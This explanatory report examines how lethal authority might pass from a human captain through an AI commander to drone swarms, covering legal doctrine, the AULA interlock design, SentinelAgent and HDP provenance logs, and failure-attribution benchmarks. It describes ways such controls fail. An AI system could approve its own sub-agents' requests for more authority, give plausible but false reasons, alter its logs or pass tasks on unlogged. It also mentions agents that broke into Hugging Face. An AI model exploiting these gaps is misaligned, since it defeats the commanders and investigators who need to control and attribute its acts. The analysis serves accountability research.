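An old legal maxim, *delegatus non potest delegare*, holds that a delegate cannot delegate. In the common-law version, as Blycha and colleagues set it out, an agent (a person who acts for someone else, the principal) may not hand the job on without the principal's express or implied permission. The rule protects the principal's choice of whose judgment to rely on. For example, a collector who asks a trusted dealer to choose a painting does not expect the dealer to let someone else choose it.

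The captain gave express permission by letting the AI commander divide the mission and letting each group delegate one level further. Permission can also be implied. An officer who gives an orchestrator a mission for twelve drones must expect it to assign them tasks, but does not necessarily expect it to give them the right to choose targets. A loose order such as "deal with the launchers" would leave unclear whether the orchestrator may give them that right.

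The rule also exempts purely ministerial acts, which require no judgment. Plotting a route or relaying coordinates probably qualifies, but deciding whether a lorry is a launcher does not. The exemption so covers much of an orchestrator's work, but not engagement authority. Some steps are hard to classify, such as interpreting "near civilians" as within 200 metres.

According to Blycha and colleagues, under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, an agent needs actual or apparent authority to appoint a subagent. Apparent authority exists when the principal's behaviour leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent has permission. This rule protects customers who deal with a company's staff in good faith, but it would be a poor rule for weapons. The gunship crew at Kunduz accepted the ground commander's authority to request the strike, and the inquiry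 still held the aircraft commander responsible for knowing the limits of that authority.

Strictly speaking, none of this governs an AI commander, because software is not an agent in law. If the AI commander is only a tool, its grants of authority are legally the captain's own, so there is no second delegation to forbid. The captain has then issued thousands of orders that no human has read. A court might also find that nobody made a decision. In *Pintarich*, a 2018 Australian tax case, the majority held that a computer-generated letter did not record a decision, because a decision requires an authorised officer to reach a conclusion by a mental process. The case is only suggestive here, because the law of war has its own tests.

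Blycha and colleagues argue that the reason for the rule may apply more strongly to machines, which can create sub-agents faster and in greater numbers than any principal could review. They propose that the responsible person give permission in advance, in a legal document that states whether an AI system may delegate and how far.

### The Autonomy Under Law Architecture

That document is part of a larger scheme, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). An independent register first ties each AI system to an identified legal person, which for a military system is the defence organisation. Legal instruments attached to the entry state what the system may do, both in ordinary language and in clauses that a computer can evaluate. Before the system acts, a component called the legal interlock checks the act against those clauses. It can allow the act, deny it or escalate it to a named person.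 If the check depends on information the interlock cannot hold, the interlock forwards it to a central system.

For a military system, one instrument names the Accountable Officer and the scope of the authority that officer delegated. Each further delegation produces a credential with a "permission ceiling", so no unit can receive more authority than the one above it holds, and the officer stays on record at the root of the chain. AgentCap and DelegateGuard enforce the same narrowing rule, but AULA adds a legal record of who is responsible. A drone's entry in the register sits beneath that of the system that delegated to it, so investigators could still attribute the drone's acts to the commander after the drone was destroyed.

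The mission plan covers a single operation. A planner writes it in the usual format of a military order and adds programmable clauses. Each clause pairs a paragraph of the order with a fixed rule that states a condition, what is permitted or forbidden under that condition, and what notice is required. The approval the military already requires also gives the plan legal effect and records who set its scope.

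Blycha and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional exercise, Operation ACME VIGIL, in which a search and rescue drone flies through mountains that are likely to block its radio link. Four clauses run on dedicated hardware in the drone, which blocks any manoeuvre that would breach them, with or without a link. Two more run on the central system, which applies them to the drone's records once contact returns. If an officer cancels the mission while the link is down, the drone stops when the cancellation reaches it. Until then, only the limits in the plan can end its authority.

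In the captain's plan, one paragraph might restrict attacks to air-defence radars and missile launchers in the marked area until 15:00. The matching clause would permit weapon release only if the target's position, label and the time all met these limits, and would require a report to the captain. A paragraph about the captain's intent, or about how much civilian harm destroying a launcher could justify, would be much harder to turn into a fixed rule. The paper accepts that such obligations still require judgment.

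For designated classes of attack, the plan could require at least two officers to consent, such as a commander and a legal officer. Each officer's interlock would hold part of a cryptographic credential and contribute it only after allowing the attack, so one compromised component could not authorize force on its own.

### A drone that exceeds its authority or loses its orchestrator

Blycha and colleagues list swarms among the defence risks. A swarm element might act beyond its authority or keep operating after its orchestrator is gone. The table applies their design to the captain's mission, and its entries on jamming are partly inference.

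| Event | With a working link | Under jamming |
|---|---|---|
| A drone tries to fire outside its area | Its interlock refuses | Its interlock still refuses |
| The enemy destroys the AI commander | The groups keep their credentials, and the register still ties their acts to the captain | The same, until their authority reaches the limits in the plan |
| The captain cancels the AI commander's authority | Every credential below it becomes invalid | Each unit stops only when the message arrives |
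| A group asks for a wider area | The request goes to a named officer | Nobody can approve it |
| An attack needs two officers' consent | It goes ahead if both interlocks allow it | It cannot go ahead |
| An attack depends on how many weapons all the groups have released | The central system decides | No decision is available |

The design deals well with a drone that exceeds its limits, as long as the interlock works and nobody can bypass it. If the orchestrator were lost, the register would still show that the captain is responsible for three groups that no longer receive instructions, but it would not give them a new AI commander. A group could not take command of the others, because its credential covers only its own share of the mission. The planner would have to name a successor beforehand.

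The strike budget also remains a problem. AULA allows ceilings for a whole collection of machines, but jamming would still force the captain to give each group an exclusive share, as in Zhu and Wang's scheme.

A planner could add a "call-home clause", which withdraws authority from a machine that has been out of contact for longer than a set time. Like a short-lived credential, this would stop a group that is out of contact from fighting on, but it would also let an enemy disarm the group by jamming its communications.

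An AI system that creates other agents poses a further risk, because it could approve its own creations' requests for more authority. AULA forbids this and requires those requests to go to the responsible person. It also limits the rate at which a collection may send requests, so that the person can keep up. If the requests exceed that limit, the interlock narrows what the collection may do or stops it from creating more agents until the person has caught up.

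### What the proposal has yet to show

The evidence for AULA on the battlefield is thin. Blycha and colleagues leave its application to lethal autonomous weapons for a later paper, even though the first defence risk they list is an attack outside the rules of engagement. They also postpone a formal specification and the mechanics of the permission ceiling, and describe their claims about preventing failures as design claims. They report no field trials. A supercomputer simulation is comparing the harm that AI agents cause with AULA and with existing controls, but it had produced no quantitative results by November 2026.

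The Autonomy Under Law proposal acknowledges other limits. AULA works mainly among registered systems, and an enemy has little reason to register. It cannot stop someone from copying an openly available model onto unregistered hardware. The system compares different parties' verdicts only after the act, except for classes of attack that need several officers' consent. Ordinary law still governs harm to people who have no contract with the parties, and in a war most of them would be civilians.

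The paper also advocates its authors' own design. It urges governments to adopt such infrastructure and warns that those without it are likely to have lower economic output. It puts the benefit to Australia at $42.36 billion within a decade, an estimate from a submission by the firm Stirling & Rose to a parliamentary committee.

### How far lethal authority may pass

Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of civil society groups, comes closest to the view that lethal authority must never pass from machine to machine. Anews reports that the coalition wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross similarly wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target humans.

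One argument for a complete ban is that someone who activates an autonomous weapon may be unable to predict which target it will strike, or when and where, and every machine that restates the order adds to this uncertainty. Another is that weighing civilian harm against military advantage depends on the facts at the moment of attack, which an earlier order cannot include. A third is that a machine can be given the power to kill but cannot be held responsible for using it, so each transfer moves the decision further from anyone who can answer for it. Finally, once states accept some transfers, they have to argue about every limit, including what "near" means.

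A complete ban would also stop some harmless transfers. If the captain approved a strike on one particular launcher and the assigned drone broke down, the group could not pass the approval to the drone beside it. The coalition and the Red Cross do not demand a complete ban. Under what they demand, autonomous attacks on radars and launchers might remain lawful with restrictions.

Blycha and colleagues argue that one machine may pass authority to another within limits that a human has set and approved. The old maxim supports them because it forbids only delegation without permission. People may also judge better in advance than during combat. At Kunduz the ground commander decided after days of fighting, with little rest and no view of the target. A planner has time to consult a lawyer and the no-strike list before take-off, although the planners at Kunduz did not consult the list. Limits built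 into hardware would also keep working when no officer could intervene.

Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, can foresee AI determining which targets to hit, the Associated Press reports, but says humans must have confidence that it will deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered". Limits on area, time and target give that confidence only for situations the planner thought of. If the planner didn't expect a family to return to the farm beside a launcher, a strike on the launcher could comply with all three limits and still kill them.

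Supporters of freer delegation argue that if drones need a human's approval to pass on authority, the enemy will jam the link just when a unit needs that approval. Drones that can reassign authority among themselves would fight on, while a force without this ability might lose its drones and the soldiers they protect. The revised US targeting doctrine is the nearest official statement of this position, but its reasoning is based on speed, not jamming. It warns that future warfare and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV. The argument about lost contact comes from DARPA's plans for self-organising agents and Enloe's case for self-reliant drones. None of these sources calls for unlimited authority, and the doctrine warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas".

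Limits set in advance can meet much of the military need. If each group takes off with its own area, deadline and share of the releases, it can fight under jamming without new authority. The hard case is a launcher that drives a kilometre past the eastern edge of a group's area after the link fails. The launcher escapes if the limits are fixed. Letting the groups extend the area themselves would expand their authority without a human's approval, which is hard to reconcile with a human remaining responsible for the decision.

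The choice between a ban and fixed limits depends on the target. A captain can reasonably judge the risk to civilians in advance when the target is a radar in an empty desert. The risk is much harder to judge when the target is a launcher hidden among farms, and harder still when the weapon targets people.

### When the order comes hours before the attack

Command responsibility makes a military superior criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. Liability depends heavily on what the superior knew. At Kunduz, the ground commander authorized the strike while the gunship circled overhead, but the captain's order may come three hours before a drone fires. On a longer mission, the gap could be days.

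*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem for cyber weapons, and its reasoning applies fairly directly to drones. A machine cannot form criminal intent, so the commander may have no subordinate's crime to answer for. The delay also lets the commander deny knowing what the system would do.

A prosecutor might reply that a commander who knew what the system could do should have known what it would do. Appeal judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia rejected a similar argument in the case of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat commander. The trial judges had read "had reason to know" as "should have known". The appeal judges ruled out negligence as a basis for liability and held that a commander had reason to know of offences only if information actually available to him put him on notice of them. Knowledge of "any kind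 of risk, however low" was not enough.

The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, sets a broader standard for military commanders. It covers a commander who "knew or, owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known" about the crimes. Malik and colleagues conclude that a prosecution could succeed under this wording but could not rely on the Blaškić judgment.

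Suppose tests have shown that the drones mistake one bus in fifty for a missile launcher. The captain knows this at noon, and at 14:05 a drone destroys a bus. Under the Blaškić standard, knowing of such a general risk would probably not be enough to make the captain liable. Under the Rome Statute, a prosecutor could argue that the captain should have expected the mistake on a road with regular buses, but would still have to show that the strike was a crime and not an accident.

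If a group had reported at 13:00 that it had mislabelled two buses, the captain would have had a specific warning and a reason to stop the mission. But a drone that decides within seconds may give no warning, and jamming could block a report. The doctrine is therefore least effective when commanders receive the fewest reports from their machines, and it gives those commanders little incentive to seek more. AULA's register would not solve this problem, because it could prove that the captain set the limits but not that the captain knew what would happen within them.

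One reply is that the state is responsible in any case. Under Article 4 of the UN International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, the conduct of a state's organs counts as the conduct of the state. The armed forces are such an organ, so the state is responsible whether an officer, an AI commander or a drone chose the target. The victim's government would not have to prove that the state controlled the particular operation. That much stricter test applies to groups outside the state, and in the *Nicaragua* case even financing, equipping and planning did not satisfy it. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", which would also make the state responsible for harm by autonomous weapons when no individual is guilty.

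This reply is convincing for claims between states, because a longer chain of machines does not weaken the link to the state. But compensation from the treasury does less to prevent the next mistake, because it does not identify the officer who set the area too wide and gives the next officer little personal reason to be more careful.

A state could also keep full records of who authorized a system without showing them to anyone at home. Malik and colleagues therefore propose that governments notify a legislative committee within 72 hours of authorizing an autonomous system for offensive operations that might affect civilian infrastructure. The notice would describe the scope of the targets and the foreseeable side effects, and confirm that someone had assessed proportionality. The committee could question the reviewers in closed session. Of the six oversight bodies the researchers compared,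 at most one could lawfully receive such a notice today, often because the law that gives a committee access to secrets excludes particular operations still under way.

For a mission like the captain's, the committee might hear of the authorization only after the last strike. The committee would learn from the notice what the captain had allowed, but not how the AI commander had divided that authority among the drones.

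## Reconstructing who authorized a strike from machine records

The machines in a delegation chain could record how the AI commander divided the captain's authority, in a form outsiders can check later, but such records are still rare. Surapani and colleagues want every consequential action by a software agent to be traceable to a human, limited to what that human delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three conditions.

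Two designs from 2026 directly address this problem. SentinelAgent checks and stores each grant of authority before an agent can use it, while the Human Delegation Provenance Protocol (HDP) only keeps a record for auditors. Both are for office and government software, so they apply to the captain's mission only by analogy.

### SentinelAgent's chain of grants

*SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026) describes a system for US government agencies whose AI agents hand work to one another, for instance while processing a disability benefits claim. To issue a grant, an agent must apply to a central program, the Delegation Authority Service, which is ordinary software and not a language model. If the request passes its checks, the service issues a token, a signed digital record with nine fields. The table shows these fields filled in for the eastern drone group.

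| Field | Eastern group's token |
|---|---|
| Identifier | A unique number |
| Source | AI commander |
| Destination | Eastern group |
| Scope | Attack missile launchers in the eastern strip, two releases |
| Intent | The task in words, plus a list of numbers that represents its meaning |
| Policies | Refer targets with civilians within 200 metres to the captain |
| Parent hash | The hash of the captain's token |
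| Expiry | 15:00 |
| Signature | Added by the Delegation Authority Service |

A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a record. Changing a single character in the record produces a different code, and finding a second record with the same code is practically impossible. If τᵢ is a token and H the hash function, its parent hash is:

hᵢ = H(τᵢ₋₁)

An investigator starts with the drone's token, looks up the token whose hash it contains, and repeats this until the captain's token appears. The hashes identify which two of the 5,400 grants below the captain's led to the shot. The work depends on the length of the chain, not the number of grants, and Patil's prototype reconstructed a 33-token chain in 0.03 milliseconds.

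If someone changes the captain's deadline from 15:00 to 16:00 after the strike, the hash of the captain's token changes and no longer matches the parent hash in the AI commander's grant to the group. But anyone who controlled the service could recalculate all the hashes and re-sign the whole chain. The prototype also uses the same secret key to create and check signatures, so an investigator who can check a token can also forge one. Patil accepts that every guarantee fails if someone compromises the service, and suggests requiring signatures from two of three separate copies of it. In a simulation, that arrangement still worked when one copy crashed or gave false responses.

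The service also compares the wording of each sub-task with the original request. A filter first rejects suspicious words such as "exfiltrate". A small language model then checks whether the sub-task contradicts the request. If the model finds a contradiction, the service overrides that result when the wording contains a routine verb such as "verify" or "calculate" and no listed suspicious words.

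This comparison would probably miss the most important change in the captain's mission. The captain's order was to attack launchers but ask first if civilians are near. "Destroy the missile launcher beside the farm" leaves out that condition without contradicting the order. The policies field offers better protection because every policy in the first token must reappear in all later ones. If the captain's staff had entered the condition there, the service would refuse to issue a drone token without it.

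Patil tested the system on 516 invented scenarios, 150 of them attacks, and it stopped every attack without blocking any legitimate requests. The comparison of wording contributed little, because two other checks, which limit each agent to permitted software calls and output types, caught all 150 attacks without it. The comparison alone caught 20 with an off-the-shelf model. Training the model on 190 examples of government delegation raised its detection of malicious examples from 1.7 to 88.3 per cent. In a separate test, the comparison caught 13 per cent of carefully reworded attacks.

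Patil created both the benchmark and the defence, and designed each attack category so that one of the checks could catch it. Patil acknowledges that a benchmark by outsiders would be stronger evidence. A program searched about 2.7 million states of a model of the design and found no violation of the six guarantees that do not depend on judging language. That supports the design, but the software could still contain mistakes.

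### HDP: a record that grants nothing

*HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) proposed a token that agents would verify before acting and reject if it had expired or been altered. A revision dated 6 October, *Human Delegation Provenance Protocol (HDP)* (Dalugoda, 2026), removes this check and forbids any service to allow or refuse an action because of an HDP token, on the grounds that a second access check gives attackers another way in. The revision is an Internet-Draft, a working document for the body that develops internet standards, and remains one person's proposal. In the captain's mission, signed credentials would determine whether a drone may fire, and HDP would record what the captain asked for and how each machine understood it.

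A request can change as agents pass it along. The draft compares this to an intern who goes out for a coffee and comes back with a pound of beans. Each step may pass every check, and no record shows where the request changed. HDP therefore keeps the human's request, in the original words where practical, along with each agent's summary of how it interpreted the task. An auditor could compare the captain's condition about civilians with the group's "Area confirmed clear" and find the step where the instruction became a report.

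The signatures are also more useful to outsiders than SentinelAgent's, because anyone can check them with a public key that cannot create new ones. But in the current version a single issuer signs every entry, so an entry that names the eastern group proves that the issuer recorded a grant, but not that the group knew of it. The issuer must also be reachable whenever an agent adds an entry. If jamming cut off the eastern group, the issuer could not sign the group's grant to the drone until the link came back. Dalugoda plans to let agents sign with their own keys in a later version.

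Each signature covers only the entries before it, so anyone can delete the last few entries and the shorter record will still pass every check. The eastern group could remove the drone's entry and appear to have delegated nothing. A receipt containing a hash of the full record, held by someone else, would reveal the deletion.

### A log for one strike

In the farm example, the eastern group finds nobody at 14:10 and the family comes back afterwards. Suppose that at 14:18 a drone destroys the launcher and kills two of the family. The invented log below combines SentinelAgent's parent hashes with AgentCap's rule that each party signs with its own key, and shortens the hashes to four characters.

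| Entry and hash | Time | Signed by | Parent | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root grant, 7c1e | 12:00:00 | Captain | None | Attack air-defence radars and missile launchers in the marked area until 15:00, six releases at most. If civilians are near a target, check with me before firing. |
| Group grant, b40a | 12:00:40 | AI commander | 7c1e | Destroy missile launchers in the eastern sector before 15:00. Maximum two releases. Confirm that no civilians are within 200 metres of a target; otherwise refer it. |
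| Area check, e925 | 14:10:15 | Eastern group | b40a | No people detected within 200 metres of the launcher |
| Drone grant, 19fd | 14:12:05 | Eastern group | b40a | Destroy the missile launcher beside the farm before 15:00. One release. Area confirmed clear. |
| Detection, 5a77 | 14:18:20 | Drone | 19fd | Missile launcher, 94 per cent confidence, 9.4 km east and 3.6 km north |
| Release, c3d8 | 14:18:31 | Release mechanism | 19fd | Grant accepted, one weapon released |

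An investigator would begin with the release, because it is the act that needs explaining, and work back to the captain.

The release entry proves that a holder of the mechanism's key reported accepting the drone's grant and releasing a weapon. It doesn't prove where the weapon landed or that it killed the two people. Investigators would need fragments, the crater and medical evidence to establish that.

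The detection entry records that the drone's software labelled an object at that position as a launcher. The label could be wrong, and the software's own score of 94 per cent may not match how often it is right. The entry doesn't show whether people were in the image, because the drone had no instruction to look for them.

The eastern group signed the exact wording of the drone grant, and the parent hash links it to the group's own grant from the AI commander. The investigator can see that the duty to check for civilians has become a statement that the area is clear. However, the drone grant does not include the hash of the area check, so the investigator can only infer that "confirmed clear" refers to the check at 14:10.

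Eight minutes and 16 seconds before the release, the group reported seeing nobody in its area check. This does not prove the farm was empty even then, because an overhead camera cannot show people indoors.

The AI commander's key signed the 200-metre rule in the group grant, but the entry doesn't record why that distance was chosen or why this group was given two releases.

The root grant was signed with the captain's key and covers the launcher, the place and the time. The signature does not prove that the captain used the key.

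The log therefore traces authority back to the captain but doesn't show that the captain authorized this strike. The captain allowed attacks on launchers but kept the decision for any target with civilians nearby, and by 14:18 there were civilians near this one. Whether the captain is legally responsible is a separate question.

### What signatures cannot show

The captain's signature does not show that the captain understood the grant. Investigators would want to know what was on the screen and for how long. A captain who signed a ten-page plan three seconds after it appeared cannot have read it, but waiting forty minutes to sign would not prove that the captain understood it. An interview would probably reveal more, as interviews did in the Kunduz investigation.

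Finding out why the AI commander chose this split is harder. If the AI commander is a language model, its log may include a written explanation, but a model can produce a plausible reason that had no part in its choice. A better test is to rerun the same model with one input changed. If moving the farm a kilometre away doesn't change the plan, the AI commander probably gave the farm no weight.

A signature protects a sensor report from later changes, but not from errors made when the report was created. Investigators could look for those errors in the image that the drone labeled "missile launcher", which is the equivalent of the gunship video at Kunduz, but the image takes far more storage and transmission time than the label.

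A signature also cannot show whether a restated order kept its meaning. People can compare the versions, but the receiving machine may have interpreted the words differently. Investigators could give the grant the drone received to an identical drone in a simulation where a family walks across the yard, and see whether it fires. If it does, the words "Area confirmed clear" probably did not prompt it to look again.

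### Missing and unreliable records

If a one-way attack drone destroys its log on impact and jamming has stopped it from sending anything first, investigators have only the grant from the group and some debris, with no record connecting the two. The grant proves that the drone had permission to attack the launcher, but another weapon could have caused the explosion. Sending the release entry just before impact would help if the link worked, but the entry would record only an intended strike.

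Clocks may disagree, particularly if jamming blocks the satellite signals that drones use to set them. HDP treats recorded times as declarations, so a signature proves who stated a time but not that the time was correct. Parent hashes are more reliable for establishing order. The drone grant contains the hash of the group grant, so the group must have signed the drone grant after the group grant was created, whatever the clocks showed.

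Hashes do not help with two events on separate branches. Suppose a scout reported the family's return at 14:18:10 by its own clock, and the release mechanism recorded the shot at 14:18:31. If each clock may be wrong by up to 15 seconds, nobody can tell which came first. For times t₁ and t₂ with maximum errors e₁ and e₂, the order is certain only if:

|t₁ − t₂| > e₁ + e₂

Here the gap is 21 seconds and the errors add up to 30 seconds, so the events could have happened in either order. Even if the order were known, it would not prove that the warning reached the drone in time. If the drone had logged the hash of the scout's report before the release, that would prove the warning arrived in time.

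Many of the records come from the system under investigation. When an AI commander writes the summaries, they are its own account of what it did. HDP's draft recommends that a component outside the agent's control write them where possible. Zou and colleagues propose linking the entries in an agent's log by hashes and signing them with a key that the core of the operating system protects. This would make it harder for the AI model to alter past entries, but it would not reveal a task that one machine passed to another without logging it. HDP cannot prevent such unlogged transfers either.

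The armed force would also own the machines, the keys and the logs. The command under investigation might appoint the investigator, as at Kunduz, and here it could also hold all the evidence. The command could send hashes of the log to an outside body during the mission. The hashes would disclose no secrets, but a log altered later would no longer match them.

A log can point to the wrong officer even if no one has falsified it. In Dalugoda's example, an agent works for both Alice and Carol, each of whom has authorized an update to the same dataset. If the agent carries out Carol's task but records it under Alice's token, the record looks correct because it fits Alice's authorization. The same mix-up could happen with two captains whose areas overlap. HDP cannot detect it, so Dalugoda tells developers to tie every action to the task that triggered it. If more than one task could have triggered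 an action, he recommends recording the choice of task before the agent acts.

The force may also have updated its software between the strike and the inquiry. HDP has an optional field for a fingerprint of the agent's model, and Zou and colleagues would tie each agent's identity to its package of code. A fingerprint can confirm that an archived copy is the right one, but investigators cannot rebuild a deleted model from it, so the force would have to keep the model itself, with its settings, maps and instructions. Investigators would need to run the model many times, because a language model may answer differently on each run.

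### Experiments on finding the failing step

If the records contain thousands of entries, investigators might ask software to find the one where things went wrong. In the 2026 investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, investigators had to piece together the actions of a great many agents, which gives an idea of the scale.

Researchers have studied this problem since 2025, when the Who&When benchmark appeared. According to *FALAT* (2026), it contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems of cooperating AI agents. For each run, people labelled the agent responsible for the failure and the decisive step, the earliest error whose correction would have led to success. The agents' tasks are mostly questions that require web research or calculation.

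Giving a model the whole log works poorly for finding where a run went wrong. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that on runs from hand-built systems, the older model GPT-4o named the right agent 59.8 per cent of the time but the right step only 6.9 per cent of the time. Finding the agent is easier because these runs involve only 5.7 agents on average, and a method can name the right agent even when it picks the wrong step.

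*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to map which steps used information from earlier ones, then traces how suspected errors spread. In one run, an agent retrieved a correct table of films, a second agent overlooked *Demon Slayer* in it, and the final answer gave five films instead of six. The method identified the second agent's step as the error, matching the human label. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) also traces dependencies but checks whether each agent used its source correctly. In its example, a program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu were the farthest-apart birthplaces of US presidents, but the next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy.

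The table gives the results for GPT-4o, DeFA with its strongest model, and BLADE. Who&When Pro is a newer benchmark whose designers inserted the errors deliberately.

| Method | Data | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, whole log | Who&When, hand-built systems | 59.8% | 6.9% |
| BLADE | Who&When, hand-built systems | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| BLADE | Who&When, automatically built systems | 66.7% | 54.0% |
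| DeFA | Who&When, all 184 runs | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| DeFA | Who&When Pro, 300 text runs | 85.4% (89 runs) | 80.3% |
| BLADE | Who&When Pro, 811 runs of one system | 84.0% | 80.9% |

The scores on natural failures are the better guide to a real inquiry, partly because inserted errors seem easier to find. Guo and colleagues also found that in 636 of the 811 runs in the last row, data left over from building the benchmark identified the inserted step. They removed that data before testing, but a method that read it could score well without diagnosing anything.

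The audit of individual handoffs also worked much better on inserted errors. When it flagged an agent for misusing a source, that agent's step was decisive in 59.5 per cent of cases on those 811 runs, but in only 11.9 per cent on Who&When. An investigator could use such findings to choose which entries to read first. But even DeFA picks the wrong step in nearly half of the natural failures, and these logs include no destroyed aircraft or jammed links.

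There may also be no single right answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) introduces a benchmark with several expert perspectives because blame for a failure can be ambiguous. At the farm, the family would have been saved if the drone had looked again, or if either the AI commander or the captain had set a rule that any area check expires after two minutes. Under Who&When's definition, the earliest of these omissions that counts as an error is the decisive one. This convention makes sense for repairing software, but it would push blame towards the top of the chain regardless of what the people there could have foreseen.

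### The smallest set of records

An inquiry that only has to name the authorizing human needs much less than a full explanation of the strike. Five records would be enough:

1. The signed root grant, with the captain's own words, the limits and a mission number.
2. Evidence of who controlled the signing key at that moment, such as the register of keys, the login on the captain's device and any report of theft.
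3. Every grant between the root grant and the drone, each with its parent's hash, together with any cancellations.
4. An entry from the release mechanism that identifies the weapon, the time, the place and the exact grant under which it fired.
5. A receipt with a hash of the chain, held by someone outside the unit and its command.

Without the second record, the inquiry can name a key but not a person. Without the fourth, it can name only someone who might have authorized the strike, which is not enough if two captains' areas overlap. Dalugoda estimates that an HDP token with ten entries is about 4 to 8 kilobytes, so a drone could send its whole chain of grants before firing, even over a link too weak for video.
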